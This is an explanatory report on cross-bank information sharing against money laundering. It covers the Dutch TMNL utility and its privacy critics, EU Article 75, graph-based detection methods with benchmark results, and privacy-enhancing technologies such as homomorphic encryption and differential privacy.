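Suppose one firm then discovers that an account belongs to an invented person. In the US, a false identity could be grounds to suspect bank fraud even if the money is lawful, so the 2026 guidance probably lets the firm share that information immediately. This is an advantage over Section 314(a), which has a stricter certification rule.

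The firm could try to trace where the account's $5,000 came from. If the money had passed through three other banks, all three would have to be registered and willing to answer. About half of firms are registered, so if registration were random, the chance that all three were registered would be roughly one in seven. Large banks probably register more often than small ones, so the odds would be better if the money had stayed among large banks.

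A general warning could work better if the actor had carelessly opened all 240 accounts on one device. The firm could then send the device's details to every registered firm. Around 21 of the 40 firms might be registered, and if they all kept device records and checked them, they would find 126 accounts holding $630,000. They would find nothing if the actor had used a new device and a new identity for each account.

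COSMIC would reach less of the money. If its six banks were among the 40 firms, they would hold 36 of the accounts and $180,000. Accounts in the names of individual mules would mostly fall outside the three risks that COSMIC initially covers. A small company with $5,000 and one unexplained payment would be unlikely to show enough red flags for a bank to share information about it. The thresholds protect the privacy of ordinary businesses, but they also help an actor who keeps every account small and unremarkable. The planned expansion will add more banks and more kinds of crime, though a bank will presumably still need to see red flags in a customer's behavior before it can share information with the others.

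## Pooling transactions from several banks: the Dutch utility and its successors

In July 2020 five Dutch banks (ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank) founded Transactie Monitoring Nederland (TMNL), a company that would pool their payment data and search it for patterns that no single bank could see. This was discovery-driven sharing on a national scale, which needed no red flags. Four years later the banks decided to wind TMNL down in its original form because they concluded that it did not fit a new EU law.

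### Five banks and 9.8 billion payments

The founders handled 9.8 billion payments a year, according to Computer Weekly's *Dutch banking's transaction monitoring utility gets green light*. The Dutch banking association estimated that criminals laundered €16 billion a year in the Netherlands, often through several banks. After a six-month study, it concluded that pooled data would expose criminal money flows better than each bank's data alone. The banks also had their own reasons to want better monitoring. ING had received a €775 million fine for failing to prevent laundering between 2010 and 2016.

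TMNL expected its first alerts by June 2021, according to Ropes & Gray's *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands* (2020). The Dutch publisher Nextens reported that TMNL planned to start with business payments and add private ones later. Full-scale monitoring depended on a change to the Dutch AML act, and Finextra's *Dutch banks to create AML transaction monitoring utility* said that change was expected. Much of the later dispute was therefore about activities that a proposed law would allow, which went well beyond TMNL's first phase.

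### From payment to alert

Suppose a building company at Rabobank pays €40,000 to each of four small firms, which bank with ING, ABN AMRO, Triodos and de Volksbank. Two days later, all four firms send most of the money to the same trading company at ING. Triodos sees only one firm receive a payment and make another, perhaps with an invoice for each. ING sees more because it holds the trading company's account, but it cannot tell that the money from all four firms started at one company. Pooling the five banks' payments would show the money spreading out from the building company and coming back together at the trading company.

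Pooled data can reveal this without customers' names. Pseudonymisation replaces a customer's identifying details with a code. According to Wielhouwer and Ferwerda's *Wetenschapstoets conform artikel 3.1 Comptabiliteitswet 2016*, an academic review of the bill for parliament, joint monitoring under the proposed law was to use pseudonymised data. A customer's code must be the same at every bank, or nobody can follow the customer between banks. The bill would have let banks use a pseudonymised version of the citizen service number, which the Dutch state issues to each resident. One person's accounts at three banks would then share a code. If that person instead controlled accounts held by three mules, the codes would differ and only the payments could connect the accounts.

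TMNL's models searched the combined data for suspicious patterns, using methods like those described in the next section. In *Consultatiereactie TMNL*, its response to a consultation by the Dutch central bank (DNB), TMNL said that a third party could develop the analysis, generate alerts and provide the computer systems, while the bank still approved the analysis and decided what to do about each alert. TMNL argued that this division meant the banks were not outsourcing their monitoring. Central bank guidance ruled out such outsourcing, according to Mondaq's *Joint Approach To Money Laundering By Dutch Banks Under Fire!* (2024).

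Each bank investigated its own customers and decided whether to report to the Dutch FIU. The banks also kept their existing monitoring systems running. To avoid tipping off suspects, they did not tell TMNL what they had found, according to ACAMS's *Dutch Banks Forge Ahead With Joint Transaction Monitoring*. This lack of feedback must have made it harder for TMNL to learn which alerts were right, and so to improve its models or measure their precision.

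### What the pilots showed

In a 2022 letter to parliament (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de Minister van Financiën*), the Dutch finance minister, Sigrid Kaag, said that pilots of a limited form of joint monitoring had gone well. But she accepted that they did not prove the full scheme would be effective, because no country yet had one like it, and she promised an evaluation after four years. The letter does not give the number of alerts or the share that was new to the banks. The share matters more, because an alert about a customer the bank has already flagged adds little.

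Siegers, in *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands*, gives the view of TMNL's chief executive, who describes its work as finding unusual patterns that individual banks cannot see. Wielhouwer and Ferwerda expected joint monitoring to help most when criminals split money into small amounts across several banks, as with the 240 accounts. Ferwerda sat on TMNL's ethics committee as an independent academic. Neither account shows how much TMNL found.

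Such a count would have been hard to use as a measure of success. Dutch authorities know how many reports banks make and how many people are convicted of laundering, but Wielhouwer and Ferwerda pointed out that nobody can tell which convictions used a bank's report. They proposed recording how many transactions were reported partly because of joint monitoring, and how often shared information changed a bank's decision.

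### The mass-surveillance objection

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, opposed the plan in March 2020, before TMNL existed. Its *Advies consultatieversie voorstel voor de wet plan van aanpak witwassen* (2020) concluded that the government had not shown that sharing transactions was necessary or proportionate. The authority argued that the intrusion on privacy would be enormous and that launderers could avoid the scheme by moving money abroad, where it would not apply.

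The authority also questioned the aim of reporting more transactions. Dutch firms report "unusual" transactions, and the FIU then decides which of them are suspicious. The authority argued that many of those reports had no bearing on laundering. According to FIU-the Netherlands' *2025 Annual review*, the FIU received over 3 million reports in 2025 and declared 92,043 transactions suspicious. Fixed rules, such as a duty to report credit card payments above €15,000, produced 60% of the reports, so most did not come from a bank's judgement that something was wrong.

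The Raad van State (2022), or Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on bills, was equally critical. The plan would cover nearly 10 billion transactions a year and 35 million customers. The number of customers is about twice the Dutch population, presumably because many people and companies use more than one bank. Payments can reveal a medical bill, a trade union membership or a visit to a casino. The council objected that the bill left the banks to judge whether joint monitoring was necessary and to arrange most of the safeguards. It advised the government to drop the idea.

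The government narrowed the bill, but the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, still called it a "banking dragnet" (quoted in IAPP's *Dutch DPA says money laundering bill would cause 'unprecedented mass surveillance'*, 2022). In a submission for a parliamentary hearing the following January, the authority compared the plan to frisking every payment when only a small percentage had any link to laundering. It warned that a customer whom banks wrongly classed as high-risk might be unable to open an account anywhere, and that the only remedy would be an expensive court case. It also warned that later governments might use the pool for other purposes. The authority doubted that the plan would survive in the EU's Court of Justice, which had already struck down a law requiring the bulk storage of communications data.

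### How the banks and government replied

The banks argued that criminals already used several banks at once, so separate monitoring would keep missing them. According to ACAMS, TMNL planned regular independent audits to keep it from straying beyond its purpose. The finance minister said that banks already processed all these payments and had a legal duty to monitor them, and that the bill would only let them do so together. Wielhouwer and Ferwerda largely agreed, judging the added privacy risk very limited because the banks already held the data.

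This reply is only partly convincing. If a person keeps a salary account at one bank and a savings account at another, neither bank sees both accounts, but the pool would combine them. Pooling cannot reveal anything new about launderers without also revealing something new about ordinary customers. Pseudonymisation reduces the harm, since TMNL's analysts would see codes instead of names, but a bank that receives an alert needs to know whom it concerns.

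The revised bill prohibited automatic decisions and algorithms whose results nobody could trace. It also excluded payments under €100 between private individuals. Wielhouwer and Ferwerda advised against this limit in their review, because a known limit encourages criminals to split their payments. The government's reply, *Reactie aanbevelingen wetenschapstoets wetsvoorstel plan van aanpak witwassen*, conceded that this was likely and that the limit would make the bill somewhat less effective. It also explained that earlier versions had no such limit and that ministers added it after the privacy criticism.

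### What Article 75 permits

EU law overtook the Dutch bill. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), part of a package of new AML rules, allows firms to form "partnerships for information sharing" under Article 75. An annex to Dutch parliamentary papers, *Verschillen en overeenkomsten bepaling over gezamenlijke transactiemonitoring uit het AML-pakket*, compares it with the bill. The main differences are these:

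| | Dutch bill | Article 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may take part | Banks in the Netherlands | Any firm in the EU with AML duties; public authorities may also join |
| Whose data | All customers, leaving out small private payments | Customers linked to higher risk, or whose risk firms need more information to judge |
| What data | Transactions | Transactions, identity details, company owners, source of funds, risk assessments and some reported suspicions |
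| Check before starting | No formal role for a supervisor | Supervisors verify the safeguards |

The EU rule therefore allows firms to share much more information about far fewer people. It covers a customer if official risk assessments for the EU and the member state associate the customer's behaviour or transactions with higher risk. It also covers a customer who falls under specific provisions, such as those on high-risk countries or politically exposed persons (people in prominent public positions, and some of their associates), or about whom the firms need more information to determine whether the customer is high-risk.

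A partnership would struggle to stretch this last category to cover every customer. Almost any account might turn out to be risky if a bank knew more about it, and searching the whole pool with a model is one way to find out. But Article 75 also limits sharing to what is "strictly necessary" for checking customers and reporting suspicions, and a rule that covered everyone would make the list of categories pointless. A bank could probably share data on a new company with several unexplained transfers, but would find it hard to justify sharing every payment made to a local bakery.

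Before a partnership starts, its members must notify their supervisors and carry out a data protection impact assessment, a formal study of the risks to the people whose data they will use. The supervisors check that the members have done the assessment and that the partnership has ways to comply with Article 75, consulting the data protection authorities where relevant. Members must record every exchange. They may share the output of AI or other algorithms only if the process had adequate human oversight, and they need the FIU's agreement before sharing a suspicion already reported to it.

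A member must also make its own assessment before acting against a customer on another firm's information. A separate article requires meaningful human involvement in any automated decision to refuse or drop a customer. The customer can ask for an explanation and challenge the decision. This partly addresses the Dutch authority's concern about people losing access to banking, although a customer cannot use the article to challenge a report to the FIU.

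If the banks in the building-company example formed a partnership and became suspicious, they could choose one bank to file a single report for all of them. The FIU would then receive the whole chain of payments at once, much as with a joint SAR in the US. But the banks would first have to show why these customers belonged in the partnership's data.

Mondaq's *Central Bank Remarks On Combatting Financial Crime*, which covers remarks from Ireland's central bank, describes Article 75 as narrower than the sharing rules in the US and Singapore. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, is writing guidelines on the article with the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority. They plan to consult on a draft in the first half of 2027. The article applies from 10 July 2027, so firms may have little time to adapt.

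### What remains of TMNL

TMNL accepted data on customers regardless of their risk, which conflicted with the EU's restriction to higher-risk customers. Mondaq reported in March 2024 that the Dutch finance minister, by then Steven van Weyenberg, had significant reservations about this restriction. O'Donoghue reports in *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations* that in July the banks decided the existing model was incompatible with the regulation and began to wind it down while looking for one that would comply. Article 75 was not due to apply until three years later.

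There is little sign of a replacement. Liza's company database entry, *Information about Transactie Monitoring Nederland*, lists an Amsterdam office and the equivalent of 41 full-time staff, based on TMNL's 2024 accounts. This is evidence that the company outlasted the announcement, but not that it still monitors payments. By August 2025, Projective Group's *EU-Anti-Money Laundering Framework Alert* (2025) listed TMNL among earlier initiatives that had failed. According to the alert, the new EU rules will let a bank outsource transaction monitoring if the bank sets the criteria for suspicious activity. One provider could then serve several banks, though combining their customers' data would presumably still have to satisfy Article 75.

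Dutch banks still work together on financial crime. In the Fintell Alliance, analysts from six banks and the FIU share an office and investigate particular threats. Its members include ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos and ASN Bank (formerly de Volksbank). Its investigations in 2025 included VAT fraud and terrorist financing through wholesalers, according to FIU-the Netherlands. The alliance relies on its members' existing legal powers and shares expertise about crime, whereas TMNL was built to search millions of customers' payments.

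### Singapore's trial and the UK's Data Fusion

Singapore began testing pooled transaction analysis in 2026. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the police, the government's technology agency and a group of banks are using past transactions from five banks to train models to spot scam-related accounts earlier. GRC Report's *FATF Praises Singapore's Financial Crime Framework as City-State Expands AI-Driven AML Defenses* describes a restricted environment in which hashing protects customers' account details. A hash function always turns the same account number into the same code, so a model can follow an account through several banks' records without seeing its number. Because account numbers are short, someone who knew the function could try every possible number and match the codes, so access controls matter as much as the hashing.

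Old data suit this training because banks have had time to learn which accounts scammers used. The model can look for features that those accounts shared before anyone complained. It would learn less about an actor whose accounts had never produced a victim. GRC Report gives no results and does not name the legal basis for pooling the data. The name "Proof-of-Value pilot" suggests that the authorities have not decided whether to use the models on live payments.

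British officials were studying TMNL's design by 2023, according to AML Intelligence (2023). In the UK's own project, Data Fusion, the National Crime Agency analyses bulk data from several banks under the same legal gateway as JMLIT. The JMLIT totals given earlier do not show Data Fusion's findings separately.

The UK arrangement avoids one Dutch objection, that private companies would be running a mass-monitoring system. But a law-enforcement agency receives the data, which raises a different concern. How serious this is depends on whether banks share data only on accounts that already show signs of crime or on a much wider set.

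### The 240 accounts in a full pool

If all 40 firms pooled every payment, analysts could follow the actor's $1.2 million from account to account without asking each firm in turn, and perhaps trace it to a single source. But if the money came from foreign banks or crypto exchanges outside the pool, the earliest payments analysts could see would be 240 transfers with nothing obvious in common. Pseudonymised identity numbers would not link the accounts, because they are in different names. Transaction data alone also would not show that the same device had opened several of them. Article 75 may allow firms to share some identity information that could reveal such a link, but only about customers who qualify, and the holder of a $5,000 account with little activity probably would not.

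A pool the size of TMNL would also cover only part of the scheme. If its five banks were among the 40 firms, they would hold 30 of the accounts and $150,000. The first phase would have covered even less because it was limited to business payments. The Dutch bill would have kept payments under €100 out of the pool, so the actor could have avoided it by moving $5,000 between two mules in 51 payments of just under $100 (treating dollars and euros as equal). Doing this for every account would take about 12,000 payments, which is tedious by hand but easy to automate.

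The loss of privacy falls almost entirely on people other than the actor. The 35 million customers in the pool would outnumber the actor's accounts by more than 100,000 to one. Even if a model wrongly flagged only one customer in a thousand, bank employees could look through the payments of about 35,000 innocent customers.

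## Finding networks in transaction graphs

Once banks have pooled their payment records, analysts must search them for accounts that belong together. They usually turn the records into a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). Each account becomes a node, and each transfer becomes a separate edge from the sender's account to the recipient's, labelled with the amount, date and time.

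### Shapes made by transfers

Launderers' transfers often form recognisable shapes. Altman, Blanuša and colleagues (2023) define eight of them in *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* for AMLworld, an IBM simulator that produces artificial bank transactions. The table describes six. A bank records every transfer to or from its own customers, so the last column gives the bank that would hold records of the whole shape.

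| Shape | Transfers | Bank with a record of all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Fan-out | One account pays two or more others | The paying account's bank |
| Fan-in | Two or more accounts pay one | The receiving account's bank |
| Gather-scatter | Several accounts pay one account, which pays several others | The middle account's bank |
| Scatter-gather | One account pays several intermediaries, which all pay the same final account | A bank that holds both end accounts, or every intermediary |
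| Stack | One set of accounts pays a second set, which pays a third | A bank that holds the whole second set, or another group of accounts that touches every transfer |
| Cycle | Money passes through several accounts and returns to the first | A bank that holds at least one party to every transfer, and so at least half the accounts |

The other two shapes are a single layer of payments from one set of accounts to another, and a chain that never returns to its start. The building company in the previous section created a scatter-gather by paying four small firms that all paid one trading company.

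Legitimate payments form the same shapes as money laundering. An employer paying its staff creates a fan-out, and a landlord collecting rent from 30 tenants creates a fan-in. In *Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence* (2024), Li, Ranbaduge and Ng stress that transaction data alone cannot establish a crime. Investigators also need a link to an underlying offence, such as tax evasion or drug trafficking.

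### How much of a chain one bank can see

Suppose A pays B, B pays C, and C pays D. Each of the four accounts is at one of *k* equally large banks, picked at random. The chance that some bank sees all three transfers is:

1/k + 2(k − 1)/k² − (k − 1)/k³

The first term is the chance that B and C use the same bank. That bank sees all three transfers, because B takes part in the first two and C in the last two. If B and C use different banks, which has a chance of (k − 1)/k, one bank still sees all three transfers if A uses C's bank or D uses B's bank. The chance of at least one of these is 2/k − 1/k². Multiplying that by (k − 1)/k gives the other two terms.

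The result is about 33% with 8 banks and about 7% with 40. Adding a fifth account and a fourth transfer lowers the result for 40 banks to under 3%.

In a chain of two transfers, where A pays B and B pays C, B's bank always sees both payments, however many banks there are. A bank working alone can therefore notice a mule who receives money and sends it on within the hour, but it usually cannot tell whether the next account holder did the same.

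Real banks differ in size, which helps detection somewhat because it makes two random accounts more likely to be at the same bank. But launderers don't pick banks at random, and one who puts the four accounts at four different banks reduces that chance to zero.

Pooling data reveals whole chains only if many banks join. If accounts were spread randomly across 40 banks of equal size, a pool of five would cover all three transfers in about 4% of chains, a pool of 20 in 50%, and a pool of 30 in about 84%.

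### Searching the graph

Analysts start with entity resolution, because a graph that splits one person over several nodes hides links already present in the records. Li and colleagues describe FIUs doing this with the reports they receive. Software compares identifying details and merges records that very probably refer to the same person or company. If Anna Berg has accounts at three banks, an analyst can then treat them as one holding. If the software misses a match, her accounts stay separate. It can also merge her records with a stranger's by mistake, and the stranger's suspicious payments then seem to be hers.

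The next method searches for chosen shapes, with the transfers in the right order and close enough in time. *BlazingAML* (2026) divides each shape into stages. For a scatter-gather, one stage might collect the accounts that a source has paid, and the next might follow their payments to see where the money comes back together. Without a time limit, the search would find huge numbers of coincidental matches, since many customers have dealt with the same shops and employers over the years. But launderers can avoid a time-limited search by moving money more slowly. Altman and colleagues set IBM's software to look for scatter-gathers within six hours and cycles within a day, so a launderer who left money in each account for a week would avoid both searches.

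*Towards Collaborative Anti-Money Laundering Among Financial Institutions* (Tian, Gong and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that marks all the money leaving one account and tracks it through later transfers. If an account receives $10,000, of which $6,000 is marked, and then sends $5,000, the method treats the same proportion of that payment, $3,000, as marked. If marked money makes up a large share of what a distant account receives, that account and the starting account may be the two ends of a scatter-gather.

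Tian and colleagues adapted this search for two firms. The first firm lists its payments to the second that trace back to a given account. The second lists the incoming payments that end up at one of its own accounts. If the two lists largely match, the accounts probably belong to the same scheme. If each list has ten payments and eight appear on both, there are 12 different payments, so the similarity is 8 out of 12, or 67%. The method excludes lists with fewer than about four to seven payments, so it misses small schemes.

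Community detection looks for groups of accounts that deal with each other more than chance would predict, without needing a shape chosen in advance. *Enhancing Anti-Money Laundering Efforts with Network-Based Algorithms* (2024) uses an anonymised graph of 1.6 million accounts at the Dutch bank Rabobank, whose customers form such groups. The graph covers only one bank, and it gives only totals for each pair of accounts between 2010 and 2020, so it is little use for studying money that moves within hours.

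Dividing a graph into communities also makes it faster to search, but can split a laundering scheme across several of them. Deprez, Baesens and colleagues (2025), in *GARG-AML against Smurfing*, measured this on AMLworld data with Louvain, a widely used algorithm. Discarding the transfers between communities removed about 33% of the laundering transfers and 23% of all transfers. The loss varied greatly with the scheme's shape, from 57% of the transfers in gather-scatters to only 4% of those in scatter-gathers.

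Another approach describes each account or transfer with numbers called features, such as how many accounts paid it or how many cycles pass through it. A classifier then learns which combinations of features are associated with laundering. A popular choice is boosted trees, a series of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

Deprez and colleagues designed a feature that measures how closely an account's surroundings resemble a scatter-gather. In the simplest case, where only one account lies two steps away, the score is the share of direct contacts that also deal with that account, minus the share of pairs of direct contacts that deal with each other. If a source account pays three mules who all pay one destination and never pay each other, the source scores 1. If two of the mules also pay each other, the score falls to 0.67. An investigator can check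 the score by hand, which helps when a bank has to explain a report.

### How a graph neural network works

A graph neural network learns its own features. It keeps a list of numbers, called a state, for each account and updates the states in rounds. Losavio, Fenoglio and colleagues (2026), in *Pricing Cross-Bank Context in Federated Anti-Money Laundering*, give a general form of the update, which in simplified notation is:

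h′(v) = U( h(v), AGG{ M( h(v), h(u), x(e) ) } )

Here h(v) is the current state of account *v*, and h′(v) is its state after the round. For each transfer *e* between *v* and another account *u*, the function M computes a message from the states of both accounts and the details of the transfer, x(e), such as the amount and time. AGG combines all the messages, for example by adding or averaging them, and U uses the result to revise the state of *v*. Training adjusts M and U until the final states help separate known laundering transfers from the rest.

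Suppose a source sends $10,000 to each of four mules, and each mule sends $9,800 to the same destination. All the accounts begin with the same state, and messages can travel both ways along a transfer. After one round, a mule's state can reflect one payment in and a slightly smaller payment out, and the destination's state can reflect four receipts of $9,800. In the second round, the destination receives messages based on the mules' updated states, so its own state can also reflect that all four payers were passing money on.

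The destination's state still doesn't show that the four sums of $10,000 came from the same source, because every account started out identical. Some newer models mark the account under study so they can detect when several paths lead back to it.

Each round extends each account's view by one transfer. Two rounds are enough for this example, but a longer chain needs more. Messages travel only along transfers, so two accounts with no path between them cannot affect each other's states.

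Most of the useful information may be in the payment details rather than the shape of the network. Deprez and colleagues trained a GraphSAGE graph neural network on AMLworld data in which about 0.4% of accounts counted as launderers. When the model used only the number of contacts each account had, about 4% of the 1,000 accounts it ranked as most suspicious were launderers. When they added amounts, currencies and other transaction details, the figure rose to 72%. At least in simulated data, analysts lose a great deal of useful information if they share only who paid whom.

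### Scores on standard datasets

Real bank data are confidential, so most researchers test their methods on simulated payments. AMLworld simulates people, companies and banks, including criminals who earn money from activities such as smuggling and extortion. It labels every later transfer of that money as laundering. Its HI datasets contain more laundering than its LI datasets.

The table gives F1 scores from Altman and colleagues. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, so it is high only when both are high. A method with 75% recall and 30% precision, like the one in the first section, has an F1 of about 43%. The boosted trees used features computed from the graph. PNA was generally the best of the three graph neural networks tested.

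| Dataset | Transfers | Laundering share | F1, boosted trees (XGBoost) | F1, graph neural network (PNA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HI-Small | 5 million | 1 in 981 | 63.2% | 56.8% |
| HI-Medium | 32 million | 1 in 905 | 65.7% | 59.7% |
| HI-Large | 180 million | 1 in 807 | 42.7% | not run |
| LI-Small | 7 million | 1 in 1,942 | 27.3% | 16.5% |
| LI-Medium | 31 million | 1 in 1,948 | 28.2% | 27.7% |
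| LI-Large | 176 million | 1 in 1,750 | 24.2% | not run |

Scores fall by more than half on the small and medium datasets when laundering is about half as common. On LI-Medium, about 37% of the transfers PNA flagged were laundering, which would be very good by the standards of ordinary bank alerts, but it found only about 20% of the laundering transfers. Some later models score higher. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) cites an F1 of 76% for models that take account of time, on simulated data from a generator called IT-AML.

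The SynthAML dataset is closer to a real bank's work. Jensen, Ferwerda and colleagues (2023), in *A synthetic data set to benchmark anti-money laundering methods*, based it on 20,000 alerts at the Danish bank Spar Nord. It contains over 16 million artificial transactions, and the task is to predict which of its alerts led to a report, as about 17% did. Jensen and colleagues measured success with AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen reported alert above a randomly chosen dismissed one, which is 50% for guessing. On Spar Nord's real alerts, boosted trees scored 75.6% after training on real data but only 63.1% after training on the artificial version.

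That gap of over 12 points shows how much worse a model can perform when it is trained on synthetic data, even data based closely on one bank. SynthAML also has no field for the other party to a payment, so nobody can build a transaction graph from it or use its scores to judge how well graph methods work.

### One bank's view against a shared view

Altman and colleagues compared banks working alone with banks sharing their transactions, using the 30 banks with the most transfers. On LI-Medium, the average F1 rose from 4.9% when each bank used its own data and model to 20.8% when all the banks shared a graph and a model. On LI-Large, it rose from 8.7% to 22.1%. They also tested having each bank keep its graph private but help train a shared model. This generally helped on the HI data, though sharing the graph helped more.

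The gap was also large in a test of patterns that cross institutions. Ceydeli, Wang and Atasu (2026), in *Federated Layer-Wise Exchange for Cross-Client Money Laundering Pattern Detection*, generated artificial graphs with planted cycles, scatter-gathers and dense two-sided groups of accounts. A model given the whole graph scored 97.1% on the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall. When they split the graph among 15 institutions that each trained alone, the average score fell to about 70%. Averaging the institutions' models at intervals during training recovered only about three points. Combining their updates at every training step, still without sharing anything about individual accounts, raised the score to 88–92%, depending on how the graph was split.

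Losavio and colleagues also found that banks that cannot pool their payments can still benefit from training a shared model. Both banks in a transfer record it, so each has some information about the other's customer. The researchers divided the HI-Small banks into between 4 and 32 groups and tested six graph neural networks. As the number of groups grew, F1 approached zero when each group trained alone, but fell little when the groups trained a shared model and each used all the payments in its own records. With the shared model, PNA's F1 fell by less than one percentage point between 4 and 32 groups, even though the share of an outside account's transfers that a group could see fell from about 37% to 25%.

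These results differ partly because the tests gave banks different information. A model that discards payments to outside accounts understates what a bank can see. The type of laundering probably matters too. A bank's own records cover fan-ins and fan-outs around its customers very well, while the planted cycles had up to six accounts and could pass through several institutions. In *FedGraph-VASP* (2026), a study aimed at crypto firms, F1 rose from 38.9% for separate models to 49.9% with ordinary shared training. Adding information about accounts at other institutions raised it only to 50.8%.

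Deprez and colleagues found no clear loss from a limited view. The largest bank in HI-Small could see on average only 7% of the network within two steps of its customers, and the 50 largest banks together could see 42%. Yet the study's scatter-gather score did about as well on these partial views as on the full graph. This is weak evidence against pooling, because in most of these tests the score did worse than guessing even on the full graph. The simulated banking system is also odd, with 30,528 banks, half of which have four customers or fewer.

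BIS's Project Aurora and Project Hertha, covered in the following sections, make similar comparisons with their own simulated payments.

### Results from real payments

In the strongest real-world test across institutions, Tian and colleagues used data from two Chinese firms, the payment platform Alipay and E-Commerce Bank, covering more than 200 million accounts and 300 million transactions. After removing irrelevant records, they searched a graph of about 49 million accounts for matching lists of payments between the two firms. They then picked 100 of the detected groups at random and checked whether the firms had already recorded the accounts as illicit.

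In 59 groups, more than half the accounts were illicit. Another 39 contained at least one illicit account, and two groups were not laundering. These results show that the search can find real schemes spread over two institutions. The 39 mixed groups are harder to judge, because a group with one illicit account could be a partly discovered scheme or a set of mostly innocent customers. The firms kept the total number of groups confidential, and recall is unknown because nobody knows how many schemes the search missed. The paper also doesn't report how many of the groups either firm could have found alone.

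In *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs*, Eddin, Bono and colleagues (2021) used graph features to prioritize real alerts inside a single bank. They cut false positives by 80% while keeping over 90% of the true ones. If a bank had 1,000 alerts and 50 were worth reporting, it would be left with about 190 false alerts and at least 45 true ones. That would save investigators a lot of work, but the method cannot find a customer who never triggered an alert.

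### Scarce labels and planted patterns

A model learns to detect laundering from labelled examples, and banks have few good ones. They know only about the cases they investigated, and most laundering probably goes undetected. If a model flags a launderer whom the bank missed, a test against the bank's labels counts the flag as an error. SynthAML is also limited, because it includes only customers who had already set off an alert. Unremarkable accounts like the 240 in the running example would never appear in it.

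Simulated data solve the labelling problem, because the simulator generates the criminal activity and can label it. But the data include only the criminal behaviour that the designers thought of. The SAML-D dataset has 9.5 million transactions, about 0.1% of them suspicious, and its suspicious activity follows 17 typologies, according to *A Customer Level Fraudulent Activity Detection Benchmark* (2024). A model that scores well on it has learned to find those 17 typologies, but might not detect others.

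AMLworld is less restricted, because its criminals also launder money through everyday spending such as wages and supplies. In LI-Large, 81,143 of the 100,604 laundering transfers fit none of the eight shapes. A search that found every instance of every shape would therefore find only 19% of the laundering transfers.

Results can change sharply from one simulator to another. Tian and colleagues gave the marked-money search full access to the graph and ran it on data from AMLworld and an older simulator, AMLSim. Its F1 was 88% to 91% on AMLSim, but on AMLworld it was 58% with more laundering and 5% with less. One reason is that illicit accounts were rarer in AMLworld. The published scores imply that they made up about 10% of accounts in one AMLSim dataset and less than 0.1% in the AMLworld datasets. The search also flagged small groups of payments that were normal in AMLworld.

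A model trained on one dataset can fail on another, even when both come from the same simulator. When Altman and colleagues trained models on HI data and tested them on LI-Small, F1 was almost zero. On LI-Medium, however, models trained on HI data beat those trained on LI data. The researchers could discover this only by testing on data with known labels, which a real bank rarely has.

A launderer who recruits mules with busy accounts would be much harder to find than one who opens new accounts for the purpose. Deprez and colleagues tested this by planting scatter-gathers in artificial networks. When the scheme had no connection to the rest of the network, a decision tree using their score had an average AUC of 97.5%. The AUC fell to 73.8% when existing accounts acted as the source, mules and destination, and kept their normal transactions. Researchers are still producing simulated datasets,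 including *Tide* (2026) and *TransXion* (2026), but realistic transactions alone won't show how launderers respond once they know what banks look for.

### When no transfers join the accounts

All these methods depend on some connection in the data. In the 240-account example, the actor could fund each account from a different outside source and never move money between them. If the accounts also never pay a common party, the transaction graph contains 240 separate pieces. Pooling more data doesn't help, because even a complete record of all 40 firms' transfers has no path between any two of these accounts.

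A shape search would find no fan-in, scatter-gather or chain that included two of the accounts. Community detection would have no basis for grouping them, and a graph neural network could not pass messages between them. The neural network might give all 240 accounts similar states, since each received about $5,000 and then had little further activity. But it would give much the same state to any ordinary saver's account with that pattern, and similar behaviour is poor evidence of common control.

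A shared party is a useful clue only if few other accounts deal with it. If all 240 accounts paid the same electricity company, the graph would link them through that company to each other, but also to perhaps a million other customers. Such hubs slow searches and produce many meaningless links, so analysts often remove them. A little-known company paid only by these 240 accounts would be a much better clue.

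The actor may eventually need to bring the money together to buy something expensive. The transfers would then form a fan-in, and the receiving account's bank could see all of them without pooled data. The actor could avoid this by making many smaller purchases from separate accounts at different sellers.

If the actor does neither, the link has to come from funding records outside the pool, or from identity or device data. An analyst can add a device to the graph as a node and join it to every account opened on it. If the actor opened all 240 accounts on one phone, any two of them would be two steps apart, even though no money had passed between them.

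## Joint analysis without handing over the data: Project Aurora and privacy-enhancing technologies

Graph methods work best when someone holds a complete record of payments, which is hard to build lawfully, as the Dutch banks found. Privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) let firms analyse their data together while limiting what each firm learns about the others' customers. In phase 1 of Project Aurora, BIS used simulated payments. The PETs it tested were homomorphic encryption, local differential privacy and federated learning, and it left secure multi-party computation and private set intersection for later work.

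### Arithmetic on encrypted numbers

Ordinary encryption turns a number into a code that must be decrypted before it can be used. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on the codes, and whoever holds the key can decrypt the answer. In one version, Paillier encryption, multiplying two codes produces a code for the sum of the original numbers.

Suppose Bank A holds $3,000 for a customer and Bank B holds $4,000. Counting in thousands, and using a key far too small for real use, Bank A encrypts 3 as 53 and Bank B encrypts 4 as 223. An analysis company multiplies 53 by 223, divides by 225 (a number from the public part of the key) and keeps the remainder, 119. The key holder decrypts 119 and gets 7. The company has added the two balances without learning either balance or the total.

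Paillier encryption allows encrypted numbers to be added but not multiplied together. Fully homomorphic encryption allows both, which is enough to run a machine learning model, but the encrypted data is much larger than the original and the calculations are slow. With either method, the analysis company could read every balance if it obtained the key. BIS also warns of side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from physical traces such as a machine's power consumption.

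### Adding noise before sharing

In local differential privacy, each bank adds random noise to its figures before they leave the building. Suppose a bank wants to report how many people paid a certain account last month. It caps the figure at 20 and adds a random number *z*, drawn with a probability proportional to:

exp(−ε|z| / 20)

The bank chooses ε, and a smaller value gives more privacy. For any two true figures from 0 to 20, the probabilities of the bank sending a given number differ by a factor of at most e^ε. If ε is 1, that limit is about 2.7, and the noise moves the figure up or down by an average of 20. An account with 14 payers might appear with 31, or with −9.

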